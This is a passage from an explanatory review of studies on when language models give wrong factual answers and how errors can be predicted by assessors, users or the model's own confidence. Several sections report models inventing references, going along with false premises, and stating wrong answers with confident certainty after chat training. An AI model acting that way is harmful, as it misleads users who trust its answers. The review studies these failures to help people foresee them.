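| Recalled with thinking, as a share of encoded facts | 95.9 | 83.4 | 12.5 |

The gap is about four times as large for direct recall as for encoding. Gemini 3 Pro has therefore encoded most rare Wikipedia facts but has trouble recalling them. Facts from other sources may be missing altogether, because Wikipedia covers relatively prominent subjects and developers probably prioritize it in training. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which contains the earlier version of OpenAI's bound, gives public meeting notes as an example of text whose facts may appear nowhere else.

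Larger models mostly improve by storing more facts. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share of facts that a model had not encoded and could not recall fell from 85% at 1 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) to 23% at 27 billion. The share that it had encoded but could not recall rose as high as 33%, even when the model reasoned before answering.

Models can recognise some answers that they can't recall, as their results on reverse questions show. GPT-5 directly recalled 83% of its encoded facts when the question was direct but 74% when it was reversed. When the models had four answers to choose from, reverse questions were no harder than direct ones, and for nine of the 13 models they were easier. A good score on a multiple-choice test is therefore weak evidence that a model will answer the same questions correctly when it isn't given options.

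Thinking helps most where direct recall is weakest. It cut GPT-5's gap between direct and reverse questions from 9 points to 2. Models designed for thinking recovered 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but couldn't recall directly, compared with at most 20% of facts they hadn't encoded. Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps a model retrieve what it has stored, which would mean it helps much less with facts the model never stored. Their conclusion seems right, because the questions don't require a chain of deductions.

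A model that is familiar with a subject can still get its details wrong. *KGHaluBench* (Robertson, Liang and colleagues, 2026) asked 25 models for short descriptions of randomly chosen subjects, with three required details for each, such as Robin Williams's occupation, birthplace and children. Small models described the wrong thing in 55% of their attempts, compared with 12% for large proprietary models. The share of required details that were wrong or missing was about 52% for small models and 27% for large proprietary ones, a much smaller difference.

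### When popularity doesn't help

Models' statements about famous subjects can also be unsupported more often than their statements about obscure ones. *Beyond Questions* (Giordano and Razniewski, 2026) asked models to list everything they knew about a subject, then checked the statements against Wikipedia and other web pages. These sources supported 69% of GPT-5.4's statements about the least popular subjects, 64% for the middle group and 62% for the most popular. For DeepSeek V3.2, the share rose from 37% for the least popular subjects to 48% for the most popular, and for Llama 4 Scout it changed little.

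GPT-5.4's result probably arose because it could choose which facts to list. The prompt suggested 50 to 100 facts for a very popular subject, 5 or 10 for a less popular one, and an empty list for an unknown one. A list of 80 facts about Napoleon will include more obscure ones than a list of five about a minor poet. GPT-5.4 did cover more of the reference facts about popular subjects (47%) than about the least popular (34%).

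As in HalluHard, unsupported statements may still be true. In the main experiment, the sources contradicted only 5% of GPT-5.4's statements and neither supported nor contradicted 28%. The fall from 69% to 62% is therefore weak evidence that the model says more false things about famous subjects. But it shows that the error rate on an obscure subject need not be high if the model says little about it.

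Models differ greatly in this kind of caution. Giordano and Razniewski also tested the models on 100 subjects that don't exist. GPT-5.4 made statements about 22 of them, compared with 43 for DeepSeek V3.2 and 91 for Llama 4 Scout.

Newer models have the same problem with names. In *When the Text Is Silent* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 recognised 95% of the most-viewed third of a set of public figures and 89% of the least-viewed third. Gemini 3.8 Flash recognised at least 98% of both groups, but it also claimed to know 20% of invented names, compared with 5% for Claude. When given a name slightly different from a public figure's, Gemini took it to mean the public figure 95% of the time, and Claude did so 66% of the time. This helps if the user misspelled the name, but not if they meant a less famous person.

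### Questions with a false premise

Calderon and colleagues found that rewording a question made no detectable difference to accuracy. However, adding a false premise to a question does affect accuracy. For example, when asked why Einstein failed mathematics at school, a model may supply reasons instead of saying that he didn't fail.

Questions with false premises are common. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) uses real questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations, and about a quarter of them rest on a false premise. The models tested, all fairly small, answered these as fluently as they answered sound questions. People go to that forum when something confuses them, so false premises may be rarer in questions to chatbots.

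*Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (Sathyanathan, Vasisht and Pruthi, 2026) measured how wording affects whether models challenge false claims. It used about 13,000 claims on health, science and general knowledge, each phrased as five requests that ranged from a neutral question to a demand for an article supporting the claim. Reasoning models from 2025 failed to challenge between 26% and 42% of the false claims overall, and between 37% and 70% when the wording was strongest.

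Those percentages exaggerate the risk in ordinary use. Most of the claims came from a game in which players try to write convincing falsehoods, and a model that writes the article is following its instructions. The increase is more informative than the percentages themselves, because it compares the same claims under different wording. A model can therefore be right about a medical claim when a user asks neutrally and wrong about it when the user already believes it. Reasoning didn't remove the effect, though it made models 2 to 11 percentage points more accurate overall.

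### Less-used languages

Most evidence on how accuracy varies by language comes from older models. *FactNet* (2026) tested GPT-4o, a model from 2024, on facts in three tiers of languages. Of the questions it attempted, GPT-4o got 22% wrong in the best-covered tier, 36% in the middle tier and 44% in the least-covered tier. Although its error rate doubled between the top and bottom tiers, it declined only 2% to 4% of questions in each tier. Facts recorded in less-used languages are often local, so some of the gap may be due to the rarity of the facts and not to the language. The gap may also be smaller in current models.

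### Citations

Going by OpenAI's bound, models should be fairly unlikely to invent references. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* argues that there is no statistical need for a model to invent article titles, because few titles appear only once in the training text. Titles tend to recur because papers cite each other.

Models still invent references. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) describes GhostCite, a test of 375,000 references from 13 models in 40 research fields. The share of faulty references ranged from 14% to 95%, and rates differed by up to 51 percentage points between fields.

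One reason models get references wrong is that a reference has many parts. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) distinguishes invented papers from real papers with the wrong authors, year, journal or other details. If a model had an independent 95% chance of getting each of five details right, it would get the whole reference right about 77% of the time.

Models can also make more errors on rarer topics within a single field, such as mental health. *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters* (2026) reports an experiment in which GPT-4o invented 6% of its references on major depressive disorder, but 28% to 29% on lesser-known conditions such as body dysmorphic disorder.

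### Facts that change

A model without web access holds facts roughly as they stood when its training text ended, so an answer it learned correctly can now be wrong. *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats a fact such as who holds an office as a series of answers, each correct for a certain period.

Users can't rely on a single cutoff date to tell which answers are outdated. *LLMLagBench* (2025) found several partial cutoffs within the same model, and the cutoffs it measured differed from those developers declare by months to years. In *How often do Answers Change?* (2026), models did reasonably well on questions with stable answers and worse as the answers changed more often. Giving the models extra context helped with changing facts but often made their answers about stable facts worse.

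Models can be less accurate about past facts than about current ones. *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026) tested models on current medical guidelines and on earlier versions of them. The models were 25% to 54% as accurate on the earlier versions as on the current ones. A doctor who asks what the guidance was when a patient was treated may therefore be less likely to get a correct answer than one who asks for today's guidance.

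Some apparent errors come from problems with the test. *When Benchmarks Age* (2025) shows that older tests can mark a model wrong for giving the current answer, because their reference answers are out of date.

### Exact figures

An exact figure is hard to guess correctly. A random guess will be right half the time on a yes-or-no question, but only one time in 365 on a person's birthday.

Dates and quantities make up many of the hardest questions. *Frugal Knowledge Graph Construction with Local LLMs* (2026) examined 124 questions that all eight of its small models failed. Obscure facts accounted for 52% of them, and dates or quantities for 26%. We can't say how much dates and quantities raise the risk of error without knowing how common they were among all the questions.

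*Do LLMs and Humans Find the Same Questions Difficult?* (2025) found that Japanese quiz questions with numerical answers were only slightly harder than average for people but clearly harder for models. Many of these questions require counting, such as "How many US states have a coastline?", so a model can get every relevant fact right and still give the wrong total.

Many wrong figures are real values attached to the wrong thing. *FactNet* found that 28% of GPT-4o's errors were swapped dates, such as a date of death in place of a date of birth. Feng (2026), in *Right Number, Wrong State?*, looked for similar swaps in models' answers about Medicaid, the US public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. Each state sets its own income limits, as a percentage of the federal poverty level. Feng asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol for three limits in each of the 50 states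 and the District of Columbia (153 figures), requesting each figure twice.

GPT-5.6 Sol gave another state's current value both times for 25 of the 153 figures, and Claude did so for 10. Some of these apparent swaps turned out to be the state's own old values. For example, Claude gave 41% as Oklahoma's limit for parents, which is Iowa's current figure but was also Oklahoma's in 2018. The models had no web access and did little or no reasoning, so users whose models search the web or reason more would probably see fewer errors.

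Accuracy varied a lot even within Medicaid income limits. The models gave the correct limit for pregnant women and infants 48% to 68% of the time, but for parents only 21% to 28%. States often set the limits for parents in dollars, so those limits change every year as a percentage of the poverty level, and the models frequently gave an earlier year's figure. It is riskier to ask a closed-book model for an exact number that differs by state and changes every year than to ask it what Medicaid is.

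## Can errors be predicted from the question alone?

Users can spot some of these risks before a model answers, such as when a question asks for an exact figure or concerns a little-known person. A computer can check thousands of questions for similar signs. An assessor is a second, usually smaller model that predicts whether a language model will answer a question correctly. An assessor that uses only the question can warn the user, or pass the question to a stronger model, before the first model starts answering.

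In the most detailed study of assessors, an assessor that used ratings of what each question demands predicted errors fairly well, even on unfamiliar tests. An assessor that used the question's vocabulary, which largely reflects its subject, did almost as well on familiar tests but no better than guessing on unfamiliar ones.

### How to score an assessor

To build an assessor, researchers ask a language model thousands of questions, mark the answers and train the assessor to predict the marks. They then test the assessor on questions they left out of the training.

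AUROC measures how well an assessor ranks answers by risk. It is the chance that a randomly chosen wrong answer has a higher risk score than a randomly chosen correct one. Suppose an assessor gives two wrong answers risks of 60% and 30%, and three correct answers risks of 50%, 20% and 10%. There are six ways to pair a wrong answer with a correct one. The wrong answer has the higher risk in five of them (the exception is 30% against 50%), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

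Expected calibration error measures how far predicted chances of success are from actual success rates. Researchers group answers with similar predicted chances, then average the gaps between each group's predicted and actual success rates, weighted by group size. Suppose an assessor gives 60 answers a 90% chance of being correct and another 40 a 50% chance. If 48 of the 60 (80%) and 20 of the 40 (50%) are correct, the gaps are 10 points and zero, so the expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.06.

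An assessor can do well on calibration and badly on AUROC, or the reverse. If it predicts the model's average accuracy for every question, its calibration error on familiar material will be close to zero, but its AUROC will be 0.5 because it doesn't rank the questions. Halving every risk score changes its calibration but not its AUROC, because the questions stay in the same order.

### What a topic label can do

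The simplest assessor looks up the error rate of the question's domain. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions in each of two domains, with error rates of 5% and 25%:

| | Easier domain | Harder domain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers | 50 | 250 | 300 |
| Correct answers | 950 | 750 | 1,700 |

When one wrong answer and one correct answer are picked at random, the label ranks them correctly if the wrong one is from the harder domain and the correct one is from the easier domain. This happens 250/300 × 950/1,700 = 47% of the time. In another 46% of cases, both answers come from the same domain, which is a tie and counts as half. The AUROC is therefore 0.47 + 0.23 = 0.70.

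A user who rejected every answer in the harder domain would reject 750 correct answers to avoid 250 wrong ones, and would still accept 50 wrong answers in the easier domain. Within either domain, the domain label's AUROC is exactly 0.5.

Knowing a claim's domain doesn't help much in predicting whether the claim will fail, even when failure rates differ greatly between domains. In the test by Fan and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5 without search failed on 44.8% of its claims in law and 85.6% in medicine. With equal numbers of claims from each, predicting failure from the domain alone would give an AUROC of only 0.72.

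A record of past results by subject or test can still help a predictor that has little else to go on. In *RPRA* (2026), models predicted how well they would do on a question, and the quality of their predictions varied greatly between datasets. Giving each model a "report card" of its results on each dataset improved their predictions, especially for smaller models and those without reasoning. But the report card covered the same datasets as the test, so the result doesn't show that such a record helps with unfamiliar material.

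### Rating what each question demands

An assessor needs information about the individual question to predict errors better than a topic label does. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) rates questions by how much they demand of whoever answers them. The method is called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). Nature published the work in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

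ADeLe has 18 scales, each running from 0 (no demand) to 5 or above:

- Eleven scales cover abilities such as logical reasoning, understanding text and working out what other people believe.
- Five cover knowledge of the natural sciences, formal sciences, applied sciences, social sciences and humanities, and everyday life.
- Two cover other sources of difficulty: how unusual the question is, and how long a competent person would need for it.

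A nineteenth measure records how hard the answer is to guess. A multiple-choice question with four options scores 75%, because a random guess fails three times in four.

The scales separate kinds of difficulty that a single rating would combine. For example, a puzzle about where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for working with numbers. A question made of ten easy sums, marked correct only if all ten are right, is harder to pass than a single sum. It has a higher time rating but the same rating for quantitative reasoning.

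Zhou and colleagues wrote a scoring guide for each scale and had GPT-4o apply the guides to 16,108 questions. The questions came from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, which are published sets of test questions. On a sample, GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with the consensus of five people. Zhou and colleagues then tested 15 models on all the questions. Scores ranged from 10% for the old Babbage-002 to 84% for OpenAI's o1.

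They used the results to draw an ability profile for each model. For Llama 3.1 405B's knowledge of the natural sciences, they took these steps:

1. They kept the questions on which no other demand had a higher level than natural science knowledge, which left 3,785.
2. They calculated the share that the model got right at each level.
3. They fitted an S-shaped curve through those shares.
4. They read off the level at which the model had a 50% chance of success, which was 4.3. That figure is the model's ability on this scale.

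Repeating the steps for all 18 scales gives the full profile, which can help explain failures. For example, a model with an ability of 2 in logic will probably fail a level-4 logic problem, even if it has a high ability in the subject knowledge involved. Larger models had higher abilities mainly on the knowledge scales. Models trained to reason did better in logic and mathematics, and also in picking out relevant information and understanding other minds. Different questions in the same domain can therefore be hard for different models, depending on whether a question mostly needs recall or reasoning.

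### Three assessors compared

Zhou and colleagues trained three kinds of assessor for each of the 15 models. The first used only the 19 ratings. The second used word embeddings, lists of numbers that are similar for words used in similar ways. They averaged these over each question to get a rough summary of what it is about. The third was a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, which they trained further on the full text of the questions.

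The researchers tested each assessor on new questions from familiar tasks, on tasks left out of its training, and on whole benchmarks left out of its training. The table shows average AUROC, with expected calibration error in brackets. The averages give more weight to the more accurate models.

| Assessor | Familiar material | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand levels | 0.84 (0.01) | 0.81 (0.02) | 0.75 (0.04) |
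| Word embeddings | 0.81 (0.03) | 0.74 (0.05) | 0.48 (0.11) |
| Further-trained Llama | 0.84 (0.04) | 0.79 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.12) |

On familiar material, the choice of assessor hardly matters for ranking. On new benchmarks, the assessor that uses demand levels is clearly best, and its predicted chances of success are off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 11 or 12 for the other two. Once GPT-4o had rated the questions, training this assessor took 4 seconds for each model, whereas the Llama assessor took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

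### Does subject matter predict errors only on familiar tests?

The collapse of the word-based assessor suggests that it does. Benchmarks differ a lot in difficulty, and also in vocabulary and format. An assessor can therefore do well on familiar material by recognising which benchmark a question resembles and predicting that benchmark's average, but this fails on a new benchmark. For example, an assessor that has learned from university entrance tests to expect correct answers in mathematics will greatly overestimate accuracy on olympiad questions.

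But the collapse has other possible causes. For the seven most accurate models, the word-based assessor's AUROC on new benchmarks was between 0.39 and 0.46. An assessor with no useful information should score about 0.5, so this one must have ranked questions in the wrong order more often than not.

The test method could explain part of that result. Suppose a model gets 90% right on one benchmark and 50% on another, and an assessor always predicts the average of the benchmark it was trained on. It will predict 50% success on the easy benchmark and 90% on the hard one. Pooling the two sets of predictions gives an AUROC of 0.26. A milder version can occur with 20 benchmarks, because leaving out a hard benchmark raises the average of the rest. Pooling would affect the other two assessors as well, but they had better information to offset it.

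Averaging the embeddings also discards word order, so "all A are B" and "all B are A" look identical. The Llama assessor worked from the same questions with the word order intact, and its AUROC fell only to 0.69. The text of a question therefore contains clues that carry over to new benchmarks, even if the averaged embeddings don't capture them.

The demand-based assessor also took subject matter into account, since five of its scales are about knowledge. But these scales are very broad. The one for applied sciences covers medicine, law, education, business and most engineering, so the assessor can't distinguish a legal question from a medical one if their ratings are the same. It still did as well at ranking familiar questions as the Llama assessor, which had the full text. This seems to me better evidence against relying on topic than the collapse of the word embeddings, because it suggests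 that a finer subject label would add little to the demand ratings.

### Accuracy also depends on how hard the questions are

Zhou and colleagues object to comparing raw accuracy across domains, because one domain's questions may be harder than another's. Llama 3.1 405B got 62% of the 3,785 natural science questions right. If testers added 500 copies of each of the 699 hardest questions, its accuracy would fall below 40%. Its ability score would still be 4.3, because it would get the same share of questions right at each difficulty level.

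As in the earlier example of geography and law, the testers' choice of questions can also create a gap between domains or hide one.

A model that makes more errors on medical questions isn't necessarily worse at medicine, because those questions may be harder. Ability, adjusted for question difficulty, is therefore the better measure for comparing a model's strengths. But a hospital that mostly asks hard questions will get many wrong answers whatever the cause, and the error rate on its own questions shows how often its staff will face them.

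### Scoring accuracy and predictability together

A less accurate model can be safer than a more accurate one if its errors are easier to foresee. *PredictaBoard* (Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues, 2025) compares two driving systems. One always detects pedestrians by day but often fails at night, so the driver can take over after dark. The other is better on average but fails at random, so the driver never knows when to take over.

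PredictaBoard scores a language model and an assessor as a pair. The assessor rejects the questions it rates as riskiest. The pair's score, called the predictably valid region, is the largest share of questions it can keep while holding the error rate among them below a chosen limit. For example, suppose a model gets 75 of 100 questions right overall, but 37 of the 40 that the assessor rates safest. With a 10% error limit, the pair can keep at least 40% of the questions.

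By this measure, even a topic label can be useful. In the example with error rates of 5% and 25%, rejecting the harder domain leaves half of the questions and an error rate of 5%, which meets a 10% limit. With a 4% limit, the label doesn't help, because both domains exceed it.

Pacchiardi and colleagues paired each of 41 language models with 12 simple assessors based on the text of the question. They trained the assessors on part of MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice questions from many disciplines, and tested them on the rest. Most assessors performed close to chance, and only a few reached an AUROC of about 0.7. With a 20% error limit, the best pairs of model and assessor kept a good share of the questions. That share dropped sharply at a 10% limit and was close to zero for every pair at limits stricter than 5%.

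These results are much worse than the 0.81 that Zhou and colleagues got from word embeddings on familiar material. The assessors and models differ, and the mix of questions probably matters too. Zhou and colleagues combined 20 benchmarks, some very easy and some very hard, so recognising the type of question helped a lot. Within a single exam, an assessor has to separate questions that look much more alike.

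The results were worse again when Pacchiardi and colleagues tested the assessors trained on MMLU-Pro on unfamiliar material, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks called BIG-Bench Hard. The model-assessor pairs could keep fewer questions, the predicted chances of success were less accurate, and the best pairs were not the ones that had done best on MMLU-Pro. An assessor's success on one test is therefore a poor reason to trust it on another.

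The researchers also looked at the most surprising results for GPT-4o. One question concerned a Detroit drug store owner who took his cash receipts to Canada each week without reporting them and said he didn't know the law required it. The assessor estimated a 35% chance that GPT-4o would choose the right answer about his appeal, which it did. Many of the other questions that GPT-4o unexpectedly got right were also long and about law or engineering. The ones it unexpectedly got wrong were short, came from several disciplines and often looked straightforward. These are only illustrations, since there were just five questions of each kind, but they show how an assessor can underestimate a model's accuracy on a subject that looks difficult.

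### What may change with newer models

Both studies first appeared in early 2025, so their models are old. When Zhou and colleagues moved from new tasks to new benchmarks, the demand-based assessor's AUROC fell by 0.01 to 0.06 for models without reasoning and by 0.05 to 0.11 for reasoning models, including a drop from 0.81 to 0.71 for o1. Most leading models now reason before answering, so the figure of 0.75 may be too high for them.

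Zhou and colleagues blame a shortage of very hard questions. The best models still had a good chance of succeeding at level 5, the top of the scale, so the ratings could not distinguish questions those models could barely answer from ones far beyond them. They propose adding harder questions and extending the scales past level 5. That might restore the assessor's performance, but researchers will need to do it again as models improve.

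Marking mistakes also limit how well any assessor can predict errors, and they matter more as models improve. Suppose a model truly gets 97% of questions right, and 3% of the reference answers are wrong. About half of its marked errors will then be correct answers marked against wrong references. The difficulty of those questions would not help an assessor identify them. An assessor that predicted every real error but could only guess at the false ones would have an AUROC of about 0.75.

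Predicting errors from a question's demands also ignores how a model tends to behave. Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) studied such tendencies in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, including taking risks and answering beyond one's knowledge, where too much or too little can cause failure. Suppose a model must choose between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. A very cautious model takes the $10 and a reckless one tries for the $500, but the middle option has the highest average payoff, at $15.

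The researchers pushed models from six families towards one extreme or the other and found that tendencies and abilities together predicted success better than either did alone. They made their new questions easy so that ability would seldom decide the result, and tendencies may matter less on ordinary questions. Still, a developer can change a model's risk of error on the same question by making the model bolder or more cautious.

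### Predicting the failures of agents

Several studies from 2026 apply these ideas to agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, such as fixing a software bug. The written request is often not enough to predict whether they will succeed. *Agent psychometrics* (2026) predicted success on new tasks in four coding benchmarks, and the predictions improved substantially on all four when they also drew on the existing code, the tests that a fix must pass and the reference solution. *What Makes Software Issue Resolution Tasks Difficult for Agents?* (2026) also used features of the correct fix. These methods are useful for people who design benchmarks, but someone who asks an agent for a fix doesn't have the solution yet.

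Researchers often run agents several times on the same task, which also makes it easier to see that a high AUROC can come from differences in difficulty between tasks. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) gives an example with two tasks from the software project Django. An agent solved one task in nine of ten attempts and the other in one of ten. A predictor that uses only those two failure rates has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 20 attempts, but 0.50 within each task. Like a topic label, it can identify the riskier group but can't predict which attempts within a group will fail.

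Differences between agents can raise the figure in a similar way. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts* (Krsteski and Meyer, 2026) used results from 497 agents on 5,230 tasks. *DARE* (2026) reports that this study showed that a predictor can reach 0.715 even if it treats every task as equally difficult, because some agents are better than others.

*Hard Issue, Weak Model, or Bad Run?* (2026) tested how well failed attempts by coding agents can be predicted. Across all attempts, a score for the difficulty of each software issue had an AUROC of 0.92, while predictors trained to detect failing attempts reached only 0.62 to 0.63. Over 99% of the comparisons behind those figures were between attempts at different issues. Among attempts at the same issue, knowing which model made the attempt gave an AUROC of 0.72, and the trained predictors gave 0.60 to 0.61. A good estimate of difficulty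 can therefore help a company decide which tasks to give to a stronger model or a person, but it can't be used to identify which of several attempts at the same task failed.

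## Can users, or the model itself, tell which answers are likely to be wrong?

Chatbot users have no assessor to consult, so they must rely on their own sense of what the model is good at and any signs of doubt it gives. A short lesson on a model's weak subjects seems to make people better at predicting its errors, although it can also mislead them. A model's confidence is often useful for spotting guesses about obscure subjects but much less useful for spotting errors about familiar ones. The training that turns a model into a chatbot can also make its confidence less reliable.

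### What people infer from a model's successes

People tend to judge a language model as they would a person. Someone who can explain quantum mechanics can almost certainly add up a restaurant bill, so a user who has seen a model do the first will trust it with the second. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) calls this way of extending past results to new questions the "human generalization function" and finds that it often misleads people about language models. When the stakes were high, a more capable model could do worse than a weaker one on the questions people chose to give it, because people who had seen it succeed trusted it too much.

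Those models are now old, but it is still worth testing whether it helps to tell people where a model fails. In a 2023 experiment with GPT-3.5, such lessons didn't help people answer more exam questions correctly when they worked with the model. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues investigated why in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right* (2025).

### Which weaknesses are worth teaching

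A weakness is worth teaching if it accounts for many of the model's errors and if the model fails often enough to justify a warning. Stringham and colleagues measure these separately. Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall within a group of questions. The error ratio is the number of wrong answers in the group divided by the number of correct ones. Suppose a model gets 100 of 1,000 questions wrong:

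| Group | Wrong | Correct | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All mathematics | 80 | 420 | 80% | 0.19 |
| Fractions | 30 | 60 | 30% | 0.5 |
| Fractions with repeating decimals | 4 | 1 | 4% | 4 |

A user who never used the model for mathematics would avoid most of its errors but lose 420 correct answers. A warning about repeating decimals would be right in nearly every case but hardly ever useful. Warning about fractions is a reasonable compromise. An error ratio of 0.5 means one wrong answer for every two correct ones, so the error rate in that group is one in three.

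Stringham and colleagues counted a group as worth teaching if its error ratio was at least 0.5. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, every mathematics subject met that threshold for GPT-3.5, as did two health subjects that accounted for 37% of its health errors. They also used 4,900 school mathematics problems grouped by the skill required, excluding one skill with 0% accuracy. On these problems, GPT-3.5 had five weak skills that accounted for 38% of its errors, while the stronger GPT-4o had one that accounted for 11%.

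Weak subjects therefore exist, but teaching users about GPT-4o's one weak skill would not warn them of 89% of its errors. Better models will have fewer groups in which a third of the answers are wrong. Stringham and colleagues suggest that a lower threshold, an error ratio of 0.33, or one wrong answer in four, might justify a warning in medical diagnosis. But lowering the threshold produces more warnings, and users who heed them give up more correct answers.

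Someone also has to identify the groups of questions a model is weak on. Stringham and colleagues tested four automatic ways of describing these groups from a model's errors, and scored how well the descriptions matched known groups, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). The simplest method gave GPT-4o all the wrongly answered questions and asked what they had in common. It scored 4.5 on GPT-3.5's weak mathematics subjects but only 3.0 on GPT-4o's single weak skill. The method from the 2023 experiment never scored above 3.3, and descriptions that scored 3 often left out something important, so the people in that experiment may simply have had poor lessons.

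### Teaching people to predict errors

The 2023 experiment also measured the lessons' success by how many questions people got right with the model's help. That is a harsh test, because someone can rightly distrust a model's answer to a statistics problem and still be unable to solve the problem themselves. Stringham and colleagues instead measured whether people could tell when to use the model.

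The 20 participants read 20 multiple-choice questions and recorded whether they would use the AI for each. They then studied the descriptions of GPT-3.5's strengths and weaknesses from the 2023 experiment and judged the same questions again. Eighteen participants did better the second time. The average gain was 0.88 standard deviations (Cohen's d), a large effect. Participants without graduate training in computer science gained 20 percentage points, compared with 11 for those who had it.

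After the lesson, participants' predictions improved for ten of the 15 groups of questions and worsened for four. Their accuracy rose from 13% to 87% for general facts and from 60% to 92% for elementary mathematics, but fell from 64% to 12% for moral scenarios and from 50% to 8% for machine learning. Participants seem to have applied descriptions to questions they didn't fit. People need to recognise a type of question before it helps much to know that a model is weak at it.

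The study probably overstates how much a lesson can help the public. It had no comparison group that judged the questions twice without the lesson, so some of the gain may come from seeing them again. Accuracy also rose from 0% to 63% on questions that matched none of the descriptions, which the lesson doesn't obviously explain. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. Stringham and colleagues first tried recruiting strangers online, but only two of the six in a pilot gave answers showing they understood the task. A lesson on GPT-3.5 is also useless in itself now, since hardly anyone still relies on that model.

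### Errors that pass without complaint

People could learn a model's weaknesses without lessons if they noticed its errors as they happened. For *Invisible Failures in Human-AI Interactions*, Potts and Sudhof (2026) had Claude Opus 4.6 label 100,000 English-language ChatGPT conversations from 2023 and 2024. Claude flagged some kind of failure in 62,557 of them, and in 79% of those the user gave no overt sign that anything was wrong. The failures include false statements and replies that missed the user's goal. In one common type, which they call the "confidence trap", the model states a wrong answer with complete confidence and the user accepts it.

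The 79% figure overstates how often ChatGPT fooled people. In 63% of all conversations, the user sent only one message, so there was no later message that could contain an objection. In longer conversations, 50% of failures had no overt sign. Even then, some users probably noticed the error and didn't mention it. On the other hand, Claude can't flag a false statement that it judges to be true, so some errors must be missing from the labels.

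Whether users object seems to depend on the domain. Among the ten most common domains, software development was most strongly associated with visible failures. Many of its users are experts, and code that doesn't run exposes the mistake. Creative writing was associated with replies that served a different goal from the user's without the user or the model remarking on it. Domains that involve factual knowledge were associated with confident wrong answers. These associations show which types of failure are unusually common in a domain, not how often the model fails there. Still, a company that judged its chatbot by complaints could conclude that it was worst at programming even if it made more errors elsewhere.

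Potts and Sudhof also gave 2,000 of the users' messages to four newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4. The failure rate fell from 42% to under 10%. Most of the remaining failures still counted as invisible, but this is weak evidence about whether people notice errors, since the simulated conversations ended with the model's reply. Errors may also become harder to catch as they become rarer, because users have less reason to check.

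### How far a model's confidence can be trusted

A chatbot that reliably indicated which of its answers were likely to be wrong would spare users much of this work. One can ask a model how sure it is, or use the probabilities it computes as it writes. For example, if an answer consists of two chunks of text with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.4, their geometric mean, √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6, can serve as the model's confidence in the answer.

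Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, used this measure to compare five base models with their chat versions, which have had further training to follow instructions and give answers that people prefer. Each model answered about 22,000 factual questions. The table, calculated from their counts, covers only the answers with a confidence of at least 95%:

| Model | Base: confident answers | Base: share correct | Chat: confident answers | Chat: share correct |
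|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2,475 | 96% | 5,499 | 75% |
| Qwen3-8B | 1,935 | 97% | 6,908 | 74% |
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 1,444 | 97% | 5,592 | 89% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 1,746 | 97% | 5,326 | 89% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2,831 | 96% | 8,788 | 77% |

The base models' confidence roughly matched their accuracy. The chat versions were confident two to four times as often, and 11% to 26% of their confident answers were wrong. As a result, they made 10 to 35 times as many confident errors as the base models.

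Part of the increase comes from the chat format. When Huang and colleagues removed it from three chat models, the models still made 4 to 14 times as many confident errors as their base versions, so most of the remaining difference must come from the training. The researchers also compared versions of LLaMA saved at successive stages of training. They found that training on example answers narrowed the range of likely next words, and training on people's preferences then widened the gap between the most likely word and the alternatives.

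The researchers tried five fixes that are applied after training, including warnings in the prompt and asking the model to correct itself. None removed more than about 8% of the confident errors while keeping at least 97% of the correct answers. Limiting how far preference training could widen the gap worked better, with up to 35% fewer confident errors than standard preference training.

These models are small and answered without reasoning first, so the leading chatbots may be better calibrated. Calibration also depends on the material, as *RPRA* showed for models' predictions of their own success. Huang and colleagues found that confident errors were most common for subjects with 10 to 10,000 Wikipedia views a month. A confidence score that works for questions about famous people may therefore fail for questions about minor officials, and anyone who wants to rely on it in law or medicine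 should test it there.

### Asking the same question again

Anyone can check an answer by asking the question again. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different birthdays for Adam Tauman Kalai, so a user who asked three times would have known that at least two were wrong.

Researchers use semantic entropy to measure how much a model's answers to the same question differ in meaning. They ask the question several times, group the answers that mean the same thing, and calculate how widely the answers are spread across the groups. Ten answers with the same meaning have an entropy of 0 bits, an even split between two meanings has 1 bit, and ten different meanings have 3.3 bits. High entropy suggests that the model is guessing.

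The method worked fairly well on the base models that Huang and colleagues tested, with an AUROC (the chance that a wrong answer gets a higher risk score than a correct one) of 0.78. On the chat versions it was 0.51, barely better than chance. When the researchers asked chat models ten more times the questions they had confidently answered wrong, the models kept giving the same false answer in 68% of cases. If a factual question has one right answer, contradictory replies prove that at least one of them is wrong, but ten matching replies don't prove that the answer is right.

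### Signals inside the model

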